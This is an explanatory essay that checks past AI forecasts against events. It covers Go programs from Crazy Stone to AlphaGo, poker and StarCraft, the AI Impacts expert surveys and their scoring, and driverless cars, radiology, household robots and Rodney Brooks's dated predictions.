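Between the bet and the match, programmers had found a way round the scoring problem. Rémi Coulom, a computer scientist at the University of Lille, wrote a program called Crazy Stone that won its first tournament in January 2006. It used a method he named Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of a move from the results of many fast, partly random games:

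1. Starting from the current position, the program follows moves that have done well so far, but sometimes tries neglected ones.
2. When it reaches a position it has not yet explored, it plays the game out to the end with quick, partly random moves.
3. It records who won and updates the winning rate of every move that led there.
4. After thousands of repetitions, it plays the move it has tried most often.

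At the end of a game anyone can count the territory, so the program needs no formula for judging an unfinished position. A common rule for the first step, published by Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári in 2006, picks the move with the highest value of

w/n + c × √(ln N / n)

Here n is the number of times the program has tried the move, w is the number of those games it won, N is the total number of tries for all moves from that position, and c is a constant. The first term favours moves with a high winning rate, and the second favours moves with few tries.

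Monte Carlo search also let Go programs benefit from faster computers, much as chess programs had. From about 2000 to 2006, extra processing power had done little for Go programs. Grace reported in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* that, with Monte Carlo search, doubling the computation added about 100 Elo points in the middle of the range, although the gain shrank with each further doubling.

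Expert forecasts became shorter, but those made in 2014 were still too long. In 2007 Feng-hsiung Hsu of the Deep Blue team predicted that a machine would beat the best players in about ten years, which was roughly right. But he was wrong about the method, expecting chess-style search to succeed and Monte Carlo methods to play no significant role. In 2014 Coulom told a reporter "I think maybe ten years", adding that he didn't like to make predictions. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom also estimated about a decade, assuming programs kept gaining about one dan a year. Both 2014 estimates put the milestone at about 2024, eight years after it happened.

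### What a straight line would have predicted

Forecasters had much poorer data for Go than for chess, because Go programs seldom entered human tournaments. Their strength has to be estimated mostly from handicap games. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* converts the results to a single scale by treating a 9-dan professional as a 9-dan amateur and a handicap of n stones as worth n − ½ ranks. The table applies that conversion to some of the best-known games.

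| Date | Result | Implied strength of the program |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1997 | Handtalk, with 11 stones, wins two of three games against trainee professionals | about 6 kyu |
| 2008 | MoGo, with 9 stones, beats an 8-dan professional | about 1 kyu |
| March 2012 | Zen, with 4 stones, beats Masaki Takemiya, 9-dan professional | 5 to 6 dan |
| 2014 | Crazy Stone, with 4 stones, beats Norimoto Yoda, 9-dan professional | 5 to 6 dan |
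| March 2015 | Crazy Stone, with 3 stones, loses to Cho Chikun, 9-dan professional | probably below 7 dan |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo, with no handicap, beats Lee Sedol, 9-dan professional | 9 dan or higher |

These figures are rough. For example, computer-go.info elsewhere rates the best programs of 1997 at about 1 kyu, five ranks above what the handicap games imply. Still, extrapolating from these figures would have produced much better forecasts than Hut's. In late 1997, the best programs were about 14 stones weaker than a top professional. Grace found that programs had gained a little less than one stone a year in the yearly challenge matches of the 1990s. At that rate, they would have closed the gap between 2012 and 2015.

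A forecaster extrapolating in March 2012 would have done even better. Zen was then about three and a half stones short of 9 dan. At the recent pace of one rank a year, programs would have reached 9 dan in late 2015; at the average pace since 1997, about 0.7 ranks a year, they would have reached it in 2017. Bostrom used the faster rate but still allowed ten years, perhaps because the professionals who lost these handicap games were veterans and a current champion would be harder to beat.

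So extrapolation would have given a date near 2016, but the forecaster would have needed some luck with the timing. Programs that won with four handicap stones in 2012 still needed about four in 2014, when Crazy Stone lost a match without handicap to Franz-Jozef Dickhut, a German amateur 6-dan. A line fitted to those years alone would have implied a very long wait. The average rate since 1997 hides a stall after 2000, a jump after 2006, a second stall, and a second jump from a method that no leading program had used in 2012.

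### AlphaGo

The new method was deep learning, which trains neural networks (large sets of adjustable numbers) on many examples. In late 2014 Go programmers began trying the kind of network that had worked well for recognising images. In November 2015 a team at Facebook described a network that played at 1 to 2 dan without looking ahead, and a stronger version that added search. MIT Technology Review's *How Facebook's AI Researchers Built a Game-Changing Go Engine* suggested that people might be about to lose their mastery of the game, though they had already lost a match to a program.

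DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, had built AlphaGo, a program with two kinds of network. A policy network gave each legal move a probability, so that the search could concentrate on a few plausible moves out of 200. A value network estimated the chance of winning from a given position, the judgement that programmers had failed to write by hand. DeepMind first trained the policy network on about 30 million positions from human games, until it predicted the human's move 57% of the time, and then improved it by having it play against versions of itself. DeepMind trained the value network on games from this self-play. AlphaGo combined the two networks using Monte Carlo tree search.

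In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion and a 2-dan professional, 5–0 without a handicap. It ran on 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips, whereas an event less than a year earlier had used two-core laptops. Four months before the match, a contributor to a forum thread, *when do you think computers 9 dan?* (2015), was sure that no professional had ever lost to a program with even a two-stone handicap. DeepMind kept the result secret until 27 January 2016. That day, Google's announcement, *AlphaGo*, said that computers still played Go only as well as amateurs, then reported AlphaGo's win.

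Even then, most Go professionals expected Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the previous decade, to win his five-game match against AlphaGo in March. Lee predicted that he would win 5–0 or 4–1. In its published games against Fan, AlphaGo had not looked strong enough to beat a player of Lee's class, but those games were five months old, and DeepMind had kept training the program. AlphaGo won the match 4–1, losing only the fourth game. The Verge's *Google's DeepMind beats Lee Se-dol again to go 2-0 up* quoted Lee as surprised after the first game and speechless after the second.

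Lee was not the top-ranked player in 2016. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, prefers 2017 as the date when programs overtook the best humans, because AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, that May. By October a newer version, trained only by playing against itself, had won 89 of 100 games against the version that beat Ke. Whichever date is used, programs overtook the best humans much sooner than the ten years forecast in 2014.

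AlphaGo only partly matched earlier expectations of how a strong Go program would work. Many had assumed that such a program would have to think like a person. In ChessBase's *Forget chess*, Fotland expected it to teach researchers more about making computers think like people than chess had, while the site's editors thought a "number-crunching brute force solution" would come first. AlphaGo relied on learned pattern recognition, which people who shared Fotland's view had thought essential, but it also required enormous amounts of calculation and could only play Go.

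Ten years later, experts overestimated the machine instead. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top player, took a two-stone handicap in three games against KataGo, the strongest Go program, and won 2–1. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reported that many experts had said even one win for Shin would be a success, and that some analysts had suggested a human might need six stones. Before the match, Shin had said that beating AI without a handicap was currently impossible, according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* (2026).

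### Poker and StarCraft

Unlike Go, poker involves hidden information. A program can't see its opponents' cards, so it has to weigh many possible hands at once and bluff often enough that opponents can't infer its hand from its bets. Early in 2016, Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Just Mastered Go, But One Game Still Gives AI Trouble* called ten-player, no-limit poker the "final vestige of our recreational supremacy" and predicted that computers would struggle for a while to win a World Series of Poker title.

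In January 2017 Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against four leading professionals and finished about $1.8 million ahead in chips. In 2019 Pluribus, from Carnegie Mellon and Facebook, beat professionals at six-player tables over 10,000 hands. Both wins were clear, but the conditions differed from those of a tournament. Both programs began every hand with a fresh stack of chips, so they never had to manage a shrinking one, and Libratus fixed weaknesses in its strategy overnight. Neither program played at a ten-player table or won a World Series title, so "a while" in Discover's forecast has no clear end date.

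StarCraft II is a video game in which players build and command armies in real time, so they must act quickly as well as deal with hidden information. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to succeed at it later than at poker. In December 2018 DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professionals, Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz, 5–0 each, but critics soon objected to the conditions. AlphaStar could take in every visible part of the map at once, while a person has to move a camera around it. Its average rate of actions was lower than Komincz's, but in some battles it gave precise orders in bursts that no human could match. Wünsch was also not playing his usual faction. In a live game in January 2019, DeepMind made AlphaStar use a camera, and Komincz won.

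DeepMind then tightened the limits on AlphaStar's view and speed and entered it anonymously on the game's public server. By October 2019 it ranked above 99.8% of active players with each of the three factions. This result would confirm a forecast that a program would reach grandmaster level by 2019, but it leaves open whether a program could beat the world's best player under equal conditions.

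## Surveys of AI researchers since 2016, checked against events

In the first Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), in 2016, researchers forecast when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. They expected AI to succeed at StarCraft later than at poker. They also expected 20 of the 32 milestones within ten years, so most of their dates have now passed. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024 with almost the same questions.

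### Who answers, and how the answers become one date

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first survey, which went to 1,634 researchers who had published at either of the two main machine-learning conferences in 2015. Of these, 352 replied (21%), most of them from universities. The 2023 survey went to authors from six conferences and journals, and 2,778 replied (15%). In December 2024 the organisers emailed 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies (10%), according to Portfolio, a Hungarian news site. After removing people they had invited by mistake, they analysed 1,580 responses. AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

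To keep the survey short, the organisers show each person only a few of the milestones. In 2016, between 24 and 52 people considered each one, and the date for StarCraft comes from just 24. By 2023, around 250 people considered each milestone.

One form of the survey asks for the years at which a milestone reaches a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and the other asks for its chance within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Either way, each person supplies three points on a curve of probability against time. The analysts then turn these into a single forecast:

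1. They fit a smooth curve to each person's three points. The curve is a gamma distribution, which has two adjustable numbers and rises from 0% towards 100%.
2. They average everyone's curves, year by year. If Fᵢ(t) is the probability that person i gives to arrival within t years, the group's curve is F(t) = (1/n) × Σ Fᵢ(t), where n is the number of people.
3. They read off the year in which the group's curve reaches 50%.

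This method can make the median date unstable. Suppose half the respondents are nearly sure that a milestone will arrive within 20 years, and the other half are nearly sure that it will take more than 100. The group's curve then stays close to 50% for 80 years, and a few changed answers could move the date when it crosses 50%, which is reported as the median, by decades. The gamma curve also assumes that every milestone arrives eventually. When someone answers "never", the analysts enter 100 million years.

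The two forms should give the same results, but they often don't. In 2016, respondents asked to name a year thought an AI-written top-40 song would have an even chance after ten years, while those asked for its chance within ten years said 27.5%. In a sample of ten milestones, the fixed-years form gave later forecasts for five, the same for three and earlier ones for two.

### Levermore's score for the 2016 forecasts

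Levermore (2023), of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, checked all 32 milestones in February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey. "Feasible" meant within a year's work for a leading laboratory, so Levermore treated anything an AI system had publicly done by February 2023 as feasible a year earlier. He then compared the milestones met with the chances respondents had given for five and a half years after the survey. He used only the form that asked for years, because the shortest period on the other form, ten years, had not yet passed.

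The experts' probabilities add up to about nine milestones expected by then. Levermore judged that ten had happened, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15. As a group, the researchers got the overall pace about right.

For the Brier score, Levermore rounded each probability down to the nearest one that respondents had stated. If they gave a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within ten, the forecast for any time in between counted as 10%. The score was 0.21, compared with 0.25 for someone who answers 50% every time. He then tested whether different dates would have improved the score. Making every date 1.5 times further off worsened it to 0.26 (another passage of the same post gives 0.27), and making every date 1.5 times nearer worsened it to 0.29. Shifts of 1.2 times also worsened it, to 0.25 for later dates and 0.24 for sooner ones. The rounding probably exaggerates these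 differences, because moving a date by a few months can turn a 50% forecast into a 10% one.

Most of the error came from six milestones that respondents had thought unlikely by then but that Levermore judged had been reached. Three involved writing code or answering open-ended questions in ordinary language. The others were transcribing speech, showing a filmed scene from a new angle, and explaining a program's moves in a game. Four milestones that respondents had given at least even odds were not reached: winning at StarCraft, winning at Angry Birds, learning Atari games in 20 minutes, and folding laundry. Levermore concluded that AI had progressed faster than the experts expected in text and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics.

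It is less clear that the experts knew which milestones would come first. When Levermore reassigned the forecasts to the milestones at random, the score worsened to 0.31, which he took as slight evidence that they did. But he tried only one random arrangement, and the average score over all arrangements is about 0.27. A forecaster who gave every milestone a 30% chance, roughly the experts' own average, would have scored 0.215, almost exactly what the experts scored with 32 separate forecasts.

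The score also depends on some debatable judgments, as Levermore acknowledged. He marked the high-school essay as not reached, three months after the release of ChatGPT. He also marked "all Atari games" as not reached, although in 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in the usual test set. Counting both as reached would raise the score to 0.26, slightly worse than always answering 50%. But he counted the World Series of Poker milestone as reached, though no program had entered the tournament.

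### The milestones in December 2026

The table compares ten of the 2016 forecasts with what has happened since. The median dates combine both forms of the question and are counted from June 2016, and the verdicts follow the one-fifth rule. The truck-driving forecast comes from a separate set of questions about occupations.

| Milestone | Median date | Reached? | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
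| Beat the best people at new levels of Angry Birds | mid-2019 | Not by February 2023 | Levermore's check | Late |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-store employee | early 2022 | Not by February 2023 | Levermore's check | Late |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time | mid-2022 | Not yet | AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of players in 2019, but has not beaten the best under equal conditions | Late |
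| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person | mid-2024 | About 2023–24 | General-purpose models such as GPT-4 ranked among the top systems in the WMT translation contest | On time |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | mid-2024 | 2021–22 | OpenAI's Codex, then ChatGPT | Early |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | early 2026 | March 2023 | GPT-4 got the top mark in the Advanced Placement US History exam, which includes essays | Early |
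| Do a truck driver's job better and more cheaply | about 2027 | Not yet | Driverless trucks work on a limited set of routes | Open |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 2049 | No known case | None | Open |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | early 2050 | 2025 | DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper; the best human score was 90 | Early |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals, and choose which to prove | late 2059 | Partly, in 2026 | AI proofs of major open problems, but people had posed the problems | Early if it comes before 2051 |

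Some of these entries are judgements. The translation milestone is a comparison with people who are fluent in both languages but unskilled at translating, whereas translation contests compare systems with each other or with professional translators. The essay verdict depends on the form of the question. Levermore's figure comes from the form that asked for years and gives even odds by mid-2023, seven years after the survey, so GPT-4 was on time. The combined median is 9.6 years, which makes GPT-4 almost three years early.

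In Levermore's check, errors in the two directions roughly cancelled out, but they no longer do. The milestones running late are still in games and robotics, while those in text and mathematics have come much sooner than forecast. The 2016 respondents expected AI to need 34 years to match the best Putnam entrants, and it needed nine and a half. Researchers were still making the same mistake in 2023, when they put publishable theorems 22 years away and solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, 27 years away.

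Unresolved-question bias makes the experts seem to have underestimated AI progress more than they may have, since the lack of an AI bestseller can't count as late until about 2055. But it can't explain the Putnam forecast, which was wrong by a quarter of a century. A feasible milestone can also be late because laboratories have little reason to pursue it. DeepMind, for example, stopped working on StarCraft after 2019.

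### From 2061 to 2042

The survey's most quoted date is for "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Researchers also estimated when machines will be able to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply. The table gives the year by which they thought each had a 50% chance of happening.

| Survey | Responses | Every task | Every occupation |
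|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The first date hardly moved for six years. A separate survey in late 2019, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), included some of the 2016 respondents as well as new ones and gave 2060. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* gave 2059, which the organisers later restated as 2060 after small changes to their code. The 2023 survey, held after ChatGPT came out, gave a date 12 or 13 years earlier, and the 2024 survey's date was another five years earlier. The expected wait had fallen from 45 years to 18 in the eight and a half years since the 2016 survey.

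The larger pool of respondents doesn't seem to explain the change. The 2023 survey added four conferences and journals, but people who had published at the original two gave very similar answers. The form of the question doesn't explain it either. In 2023, even with the form that produced later dates, the estimate was 34 years until the milestone, down from 37 years for both forms combined in 2022.

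Forecasts for individual tasks changed much less. Grace and colleagues found that between 2022 and 2023, forecasts for 21 of the 32 original tasks moved earlier and 11 moved later, with an average shift of one year. Respondents may have seen something that made the last and hardest tasks look easier without affecting the near ones. Or they may be so unsure of their long-range dates that a year of exciting news can change them by a decade.

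All three revisions of the date for every task moved it earlier. If forecasters used all the evidence they had, their revisions should be hard to predict, because anyone who expects to move a forecast earlier next year has a reason to do it now. Three revisions are a very small sample, and one surprise could account for the largest. Still, the revisions fit the record in text and mathematics, where milestones arrived well before the forecast dates.

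### Every task, but not every occupation

In the 2024 survey, respondents gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task by 2042 and the same chance of doing every occupation by 2098, 56 years later. In 2023 the gap was about 70 years. These gaps are hard to make sense of, because an occupation consists of tasks. A machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every job too, or be very close to it.

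Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers differ so much, but suggest several possible reasons. Only the question about tasks includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. The question about occupations comes after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and thinking about real jobs may make full automation seem further away. Respondents may also picture physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". And some may be forecasting when employers will replace people, although the question is explicitly about feasibility.

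Just before giving a date for all occupations, respondents named a job they expected to be among the last automated. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers. AI has since advanced fastest in those areas, so at least some respondents seem to have judged jobs by how hard they are for people. People had made the same mistake in their expectations about the chess championship.

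The 56-year gap suggests that many respondents had no date in mind for machines that could do all human work, and that they worked out answers on the spot that depended heavily on the wording. Averaging over thousands of people doesn't remove that kind of error, because everyone who answers a given version reads the same words. Adamczewski's range for the 2023 survey, which pools the two questions, reflects the uncertainty better than either date alone, but it covers more than half a century.

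The forecasts for narrower milestones deserve more trust because they describe something a person can picture, such as a folded shirt or a history essay, and events have tested some of them. As Levermore pointed out, his result is little evidence about the accuracy of the forecasts of 2042 or 2098, because skill at forecasting over six years may not carry over to thirty.

### Criticisms of the surveys

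Many complaints about the surveys, including those in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, concern the questions on human extinction. The low response rate also affects the forecast dates. If 85% or 90% of the people invited don't answer, those who do might have unusual views.

According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a 15% response rate is normal for a survey of this size. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median of 26%, but only about 10% would be expected when more than 20,000 people are invited. A recent survey of AI researchers with similar recruitment got 4%. The organisers also try to avoid attracting people with strong opinions. They write to each author individually and describe the topic vaguely, and in 2023 they offered $50 for taking part. About 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 reached the end, so few can have quit because they disliked the content.

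These replies are fairly convincing against the worry that enthusiasts crowded out everyone else, but they can't rule out differences that the organisers didn't measure. The differences they did measure would shift the forecast in more than one direction. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average person contacted, and they expect an earlier date for machines being able to do every task. In 2016 they put it 30 years away, compared with 74 for North Americans. A balanced sample would therefore probably have given a slightly earlier date.

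AI Impacts largely accepts the criticism about framing. It includes both forms of the question in every survey so that readers can see how much the wording matters, and it describes the results as rough estimates, not reliable forecasts. This is a good reason to keep asking the questions, but it doesn't make any single headline year more dependable.

The criticism that the survey includes too few people from the leading AI companies is harder to answer. The survey finds its respondents through papers at conferences where those companies now publish less. According to Portfolio, the organisers think the 2024 sample probably has too few of these researchers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the opposite worry, that surveys of experts may include too many people who are optimistic about their own field. Both could be true if AI researchers expect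 faster progress than outsiders do, and company researchers expect the fastest progress.

There is some evidence for the second part. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at leading laboratories. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a larger comparison, reports that 91% of Anthropic staff expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. That comparison leaves out academic AI researchers, and Anthropic staff have both inside knowledge and a stake in their company's success.

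*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored forecasts against the previous 18 months and found that company leaders' forecasts were only a little too optimistic, and closer than those of AI experts, who had expected slower progress. Including more laboratory staff in the sample would probably have improved ESPAI's dates for text and mathematics. But earlier dates would have made the forecasts worse for laundry and Angry Birds, where the 2016 respondents were already too optimistic.

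## Predictions that ran late: driverless cars, radiology and household robots

The 2016 survey's date for driverless trucks, about 2027, is now close. Company leaders made bolder forecasts about cars and usually named a year. The table shows how five of their best-known forecasts turned out.

| Forecast | Made | Deadline | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google: ordinary people will be able to ride in self-driving cars | 2012 | 2017 | Waymo, Google's former car project, opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix in October 2020 | Late |
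| Ford: a ride service using cars with no steering wheel or pedals | August 2016 | 2021 | Ford wound up its partner Argo AI in 2022 without launching one | Late |
| Elon Musk: a Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York without a single touch | October 2016 | End of 2017 | Tesla did not make the drive in 2017 or 2018 | Late |
| General Motors (GM): a driverless ride service in big cities | November 2017 | 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise opened one in San Francisco in 2022 | Late |
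| Musk: more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road | April 2019 | 2020 | About 30 in Austin in 2025, each with a Tesla employee on board | Late |

*Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) lists 20 forecasts about driverless cars that executives had made by about 2017. Eighteen had fallen due by the end of 2025, and Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the vacuum-cleaner company iRobot, counts none of them as fulfilled, even late. By his strict standard, a car that sometimes gets help from remote staff is not driverless.

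### Where driverless taxis run now

Cruise was the first company to run a regular driverless service in the centre of a major American city. In 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit, and Cruise was not open about what had happened. GM suspended the service that year and disbanded it in December 2024.

Waymo has led the US market since then. Its weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, and eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* suggested that at this rate they would probably reach a million by early 2026. Extrapolating the trend worked well for chess ratings, but here it gave a date that was too early. Waymo provided just over 400,000 rides a week in February 2026, according to Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026), and 500,000 in March, according to Oh's *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi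 rides every week*.

In February, Waymo (2026) said it was on track for more than a million rides a week by the end of the year. In late October, TechCentral.ie's *Shares in Google owner Alphabet plummet on profit miss, ad slowdown* (2026) still gave the figure as "more than 500,000", across 15 US metropolitan areas. Unless that number was well out of date, Waymo would have to nearly double its weekly rides in two months to meet its forecast.

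The safety figures are good, though most of them come from the operator. Waymo compared its crash record over 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, with estimates for human drivers covering the same distance in the same five areas. It reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The second figure amounts to 55 fewer crashes, or about three where human drivers would have had an estimated 58. An earlier peer-reviewed study, covering 56 million miles, found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries. Hawkins (2026) reported in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates call the company's data incomplete. The record is also too short to settle whether the cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. Americans suffer a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to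 cause only about three over this distance.

Waymo's cars still need people. Remote staff tell a car what to do when its software can't handle a situation, and gig workers earn around $20 for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. Driverless car companies don't publish how often their cars need remote help. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a request for a person to confirm. So many requests arrived at once that the replies came late and stationary cars blocked junctions. Brooks (2026) reports in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that Waymo cut back its freeway driving in May 2026 after several safety incidents.

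Tesla is much further behind. In October 2025 Musk said the Austin service would grow to 500 cars by the end of the year, but by November he was talking about doubling the fleet to about 60. He also wanted to expand to six more cities by the end of 2025, and Brooks found the service in none of them. In mid-2026 Brooks still did not count Tesla as a driverless service because its taxis had a driver on board or a staffed car following behind.

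Brin's forecast that ordinary people would be able to ride in self-driving cars therefore came true about three years late. Such rides are now routine in parts of some large American cities. The more ambitious forecasts have not come true. In January 2026 no company claimed to have a car that could drive anywhere in any conditions, which is roughly what buyers of a self-driving family car had been led to expect.

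### Radiology

In autumn 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it completely obvious that "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists", though he added that it might take ten. Those deadlines fell in late 2021 and late 2026, and both have now passed.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks as missed the forecast that AI would displace radiologists by about 2021. The number of radiologists in the United States rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, an increase of 17.3%. A 2025 projection has the supply growing by another 25.7% by 2055, with a shortage persisting.

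Hinton's prediction, however, was about accuracy, which the number of radiologists doesn't measure. On some narrow tasks he was about right. By January 2020 a Google system had outperformed all six radiologists in a test of reading mammograms. In a later Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists who used AI found 29% more cancers than those working in the usual way, with 44% less reading. But both results concern only mammograms and breast cancer. Hospital radiologists read scans of every part of the body for hundreds of possible conditions, advise other doctors and carry out procedures. In 2025 Hinton told The New York Times that he had meant only the analysis of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

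His advice to stop training radiologists was worse than his forecast. A doctor who began the usual five years of American radiology training in 2016 would have finished in 2021, when the profession was short of staff. Closing the training programmes would have been justified only if AI could do the whole job, hospitals trusted it to work alone, and demand for scans stayed low enough for fewer people to meet it. Better accuracy on mammograms is weak evidence for any of these conditions. If each scan takes less of a radiologist's time but doctors order many more scans, employers may need as many radiologists as before.

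### Robots that do housework

Forecasts about household robots have recently been too pessimistic as well. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson set 15 challenges for robots, such as turning a key in a lock, frying an egg and putting it on a plate, and buttoning a shirt before hanging it up. He expected the hardest to take a year to eighteen months. The company Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 within about three months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. Holson had thought home robots were at least 15 years away, and now says at least six.

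The robots learned by imitation. A person steered the robot through a task by remote control hundreds of times, and a model trained on the recordings. Holson warned that the same robot might fail with another table, different lighting or a different sock. A video of a robot folding clothes is therefore weak evidence that robots have reached the 2016 survey's milestone, which required them to match a shop employee in quality and speed.

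In Google DeepMind's 2026 results, robots' success depended heavily on the task and the hand. In July Google DeepMind (2026) announced its first model that could control a humanoid's whole body. With five-fingered hands, the robot succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in. It tied a rubbish bag in 44% of attempts, closed a ziplock bag in 40% and managed a dustpan in 32%, according to Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. A robot with simple two-fingered grippers did better on its own tests, reaching almost 90% on precise insertion.

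The next version, Gemini Robotics 2.5, was used in two Mercedes-Benz factories, in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid called Apollo 2 took loose metal brackets out of bins and laid them in trays in the order each car needed. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reported in November that it succeeded 96% of the time, in what the company calls a pilot. This is useful work on a live production line, but a household can't keep a robot's tasks as uniform from day to day as a factory can.

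A simulation published on 25 November 2026 tested whether general-purpose language models can run a robot they were not built for. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had nine models write code to steer a virtual humanoid through ten household and industrial tasks, while a separate controller kept it upright. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of 100 attempts. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, by Laurente-Ticong, reported that all nine earned full marks for navigating a warehouse, but none got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they racked five dishes in total. The models struggled mostly with grasping. When the robot did get a box onto a shelf, it had squeezed the box between its palms.

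These scores understate what robots in general can do with their hands. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* reports that, on another benchmark, the strongest specialised robot models handled objects more precisely than the earlier GPT-6 Astra, although Astra averaged higher because it did so well on tasks that needed general knowledge. Anthropic also found in July that language models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, and do much better when they supervise a controller trained for the purpose.

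Robots can do many household chores in demonstrations, some of them reliably, but they still cannot do general housework. The head of one humanoid robot company has forecast that its robots will be in 10% of American households by 2030, or roughly 13 million homes. Brooks replied that no technology has ever spread nearly that fast.

### Brooks's predictions of 2018

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a long list of dated predictions about cars, robots and space travel, and he has scored them every year since. Most take the form "no earlier than" a given date, so they fail only if the event comes too soon and count as right if it never happens. The table shows some of his main predictions about AI.

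| Milestone | Brooks's date in 2018 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | Waymo serves 15 metropolitan areas |
| Driverless taxis in a major US city that pick up and drop off anywhere within an area | No earlier than 2032 | A service much like this was running in San Francisco by 2024 |
| Lab demonstration of a robot that can get around almost any US home | No earlier than 2026 | None by mid-2026, by Brooks's account |
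| A robot that gives older people several kinds of physical help | No earlier than 2028 | No reliable demonstration of even one kind by mid-2026, by Brooks's account |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | No earlier than 2030, and by 2040 | Open |
| AI's "next big thing" beyond deep learning | Between 2023 and 2027 | Brooks counts language models, in 2023 |

His forecasts were far closer than the car executives', and he thinks they were slightly too optimistic overall. He was most clearly too pessimistic about San Francisco. He acknowledges that Waymo's service there looks and feels like the one he had said would not arrive before 2032, and that it came eight years sooner. He maintains that his forecast was accurate because, he says, everyone in 2018 meant cars that needed no human help. In his mid-2026 update, he agreed to count services with remote helpers when scoring his forecast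 about 50 cities. That forecast holds under the looser definition, but the San Francisco forecast does not.

Brooks also gives himself a generous score on language models. He predicted that something new would take over from deep learning between 2023 and 2027, and that the key paper already existed. The date was good, and so was the guess about the paper, which had appeared in June 2017. But by his own account of how they work, language models are a form of deep learning, so they hardly count as its successor. He had also expected the popular press to announce the end of the deep-learning era by 2020. He admits that he had no idea language models were coming.

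His choice of questions shows the same gap. Apart from an agent that can hold a conversation and remember it, his list has almost nothing on language, programming or mathematics, where AI has since improved fastest. He had expected that agent to be in use by 2025, and marked himself too optimistic because, he said, language models keep no lasting memory. That verdict is debatable, because ChatGPT has been able to carry information between conversations since 2024. His scorecard is good evidence that robots and driverless cars spread slowly, but it would be very misleading as a record of AI as a whole.

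### Why these forecasts were late

A lack of training data best explains why household robots ran late. Language models could learn from trillions of words already on the internet, but robots have no similar store of recorded movements, according to Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026). Yin, Huang and colleagues write in *Genie Sim 3.0* (2026) that collecting the data in the physical world is prohibitively expensive, and they generate simulated scenes instead. One dataset used to give Gemini Robotics 2.5 a sense of touch holds 5,000 hours of handling objects (Infobae, *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas*, 2026), which is about two and a half years of full-time work for one person.

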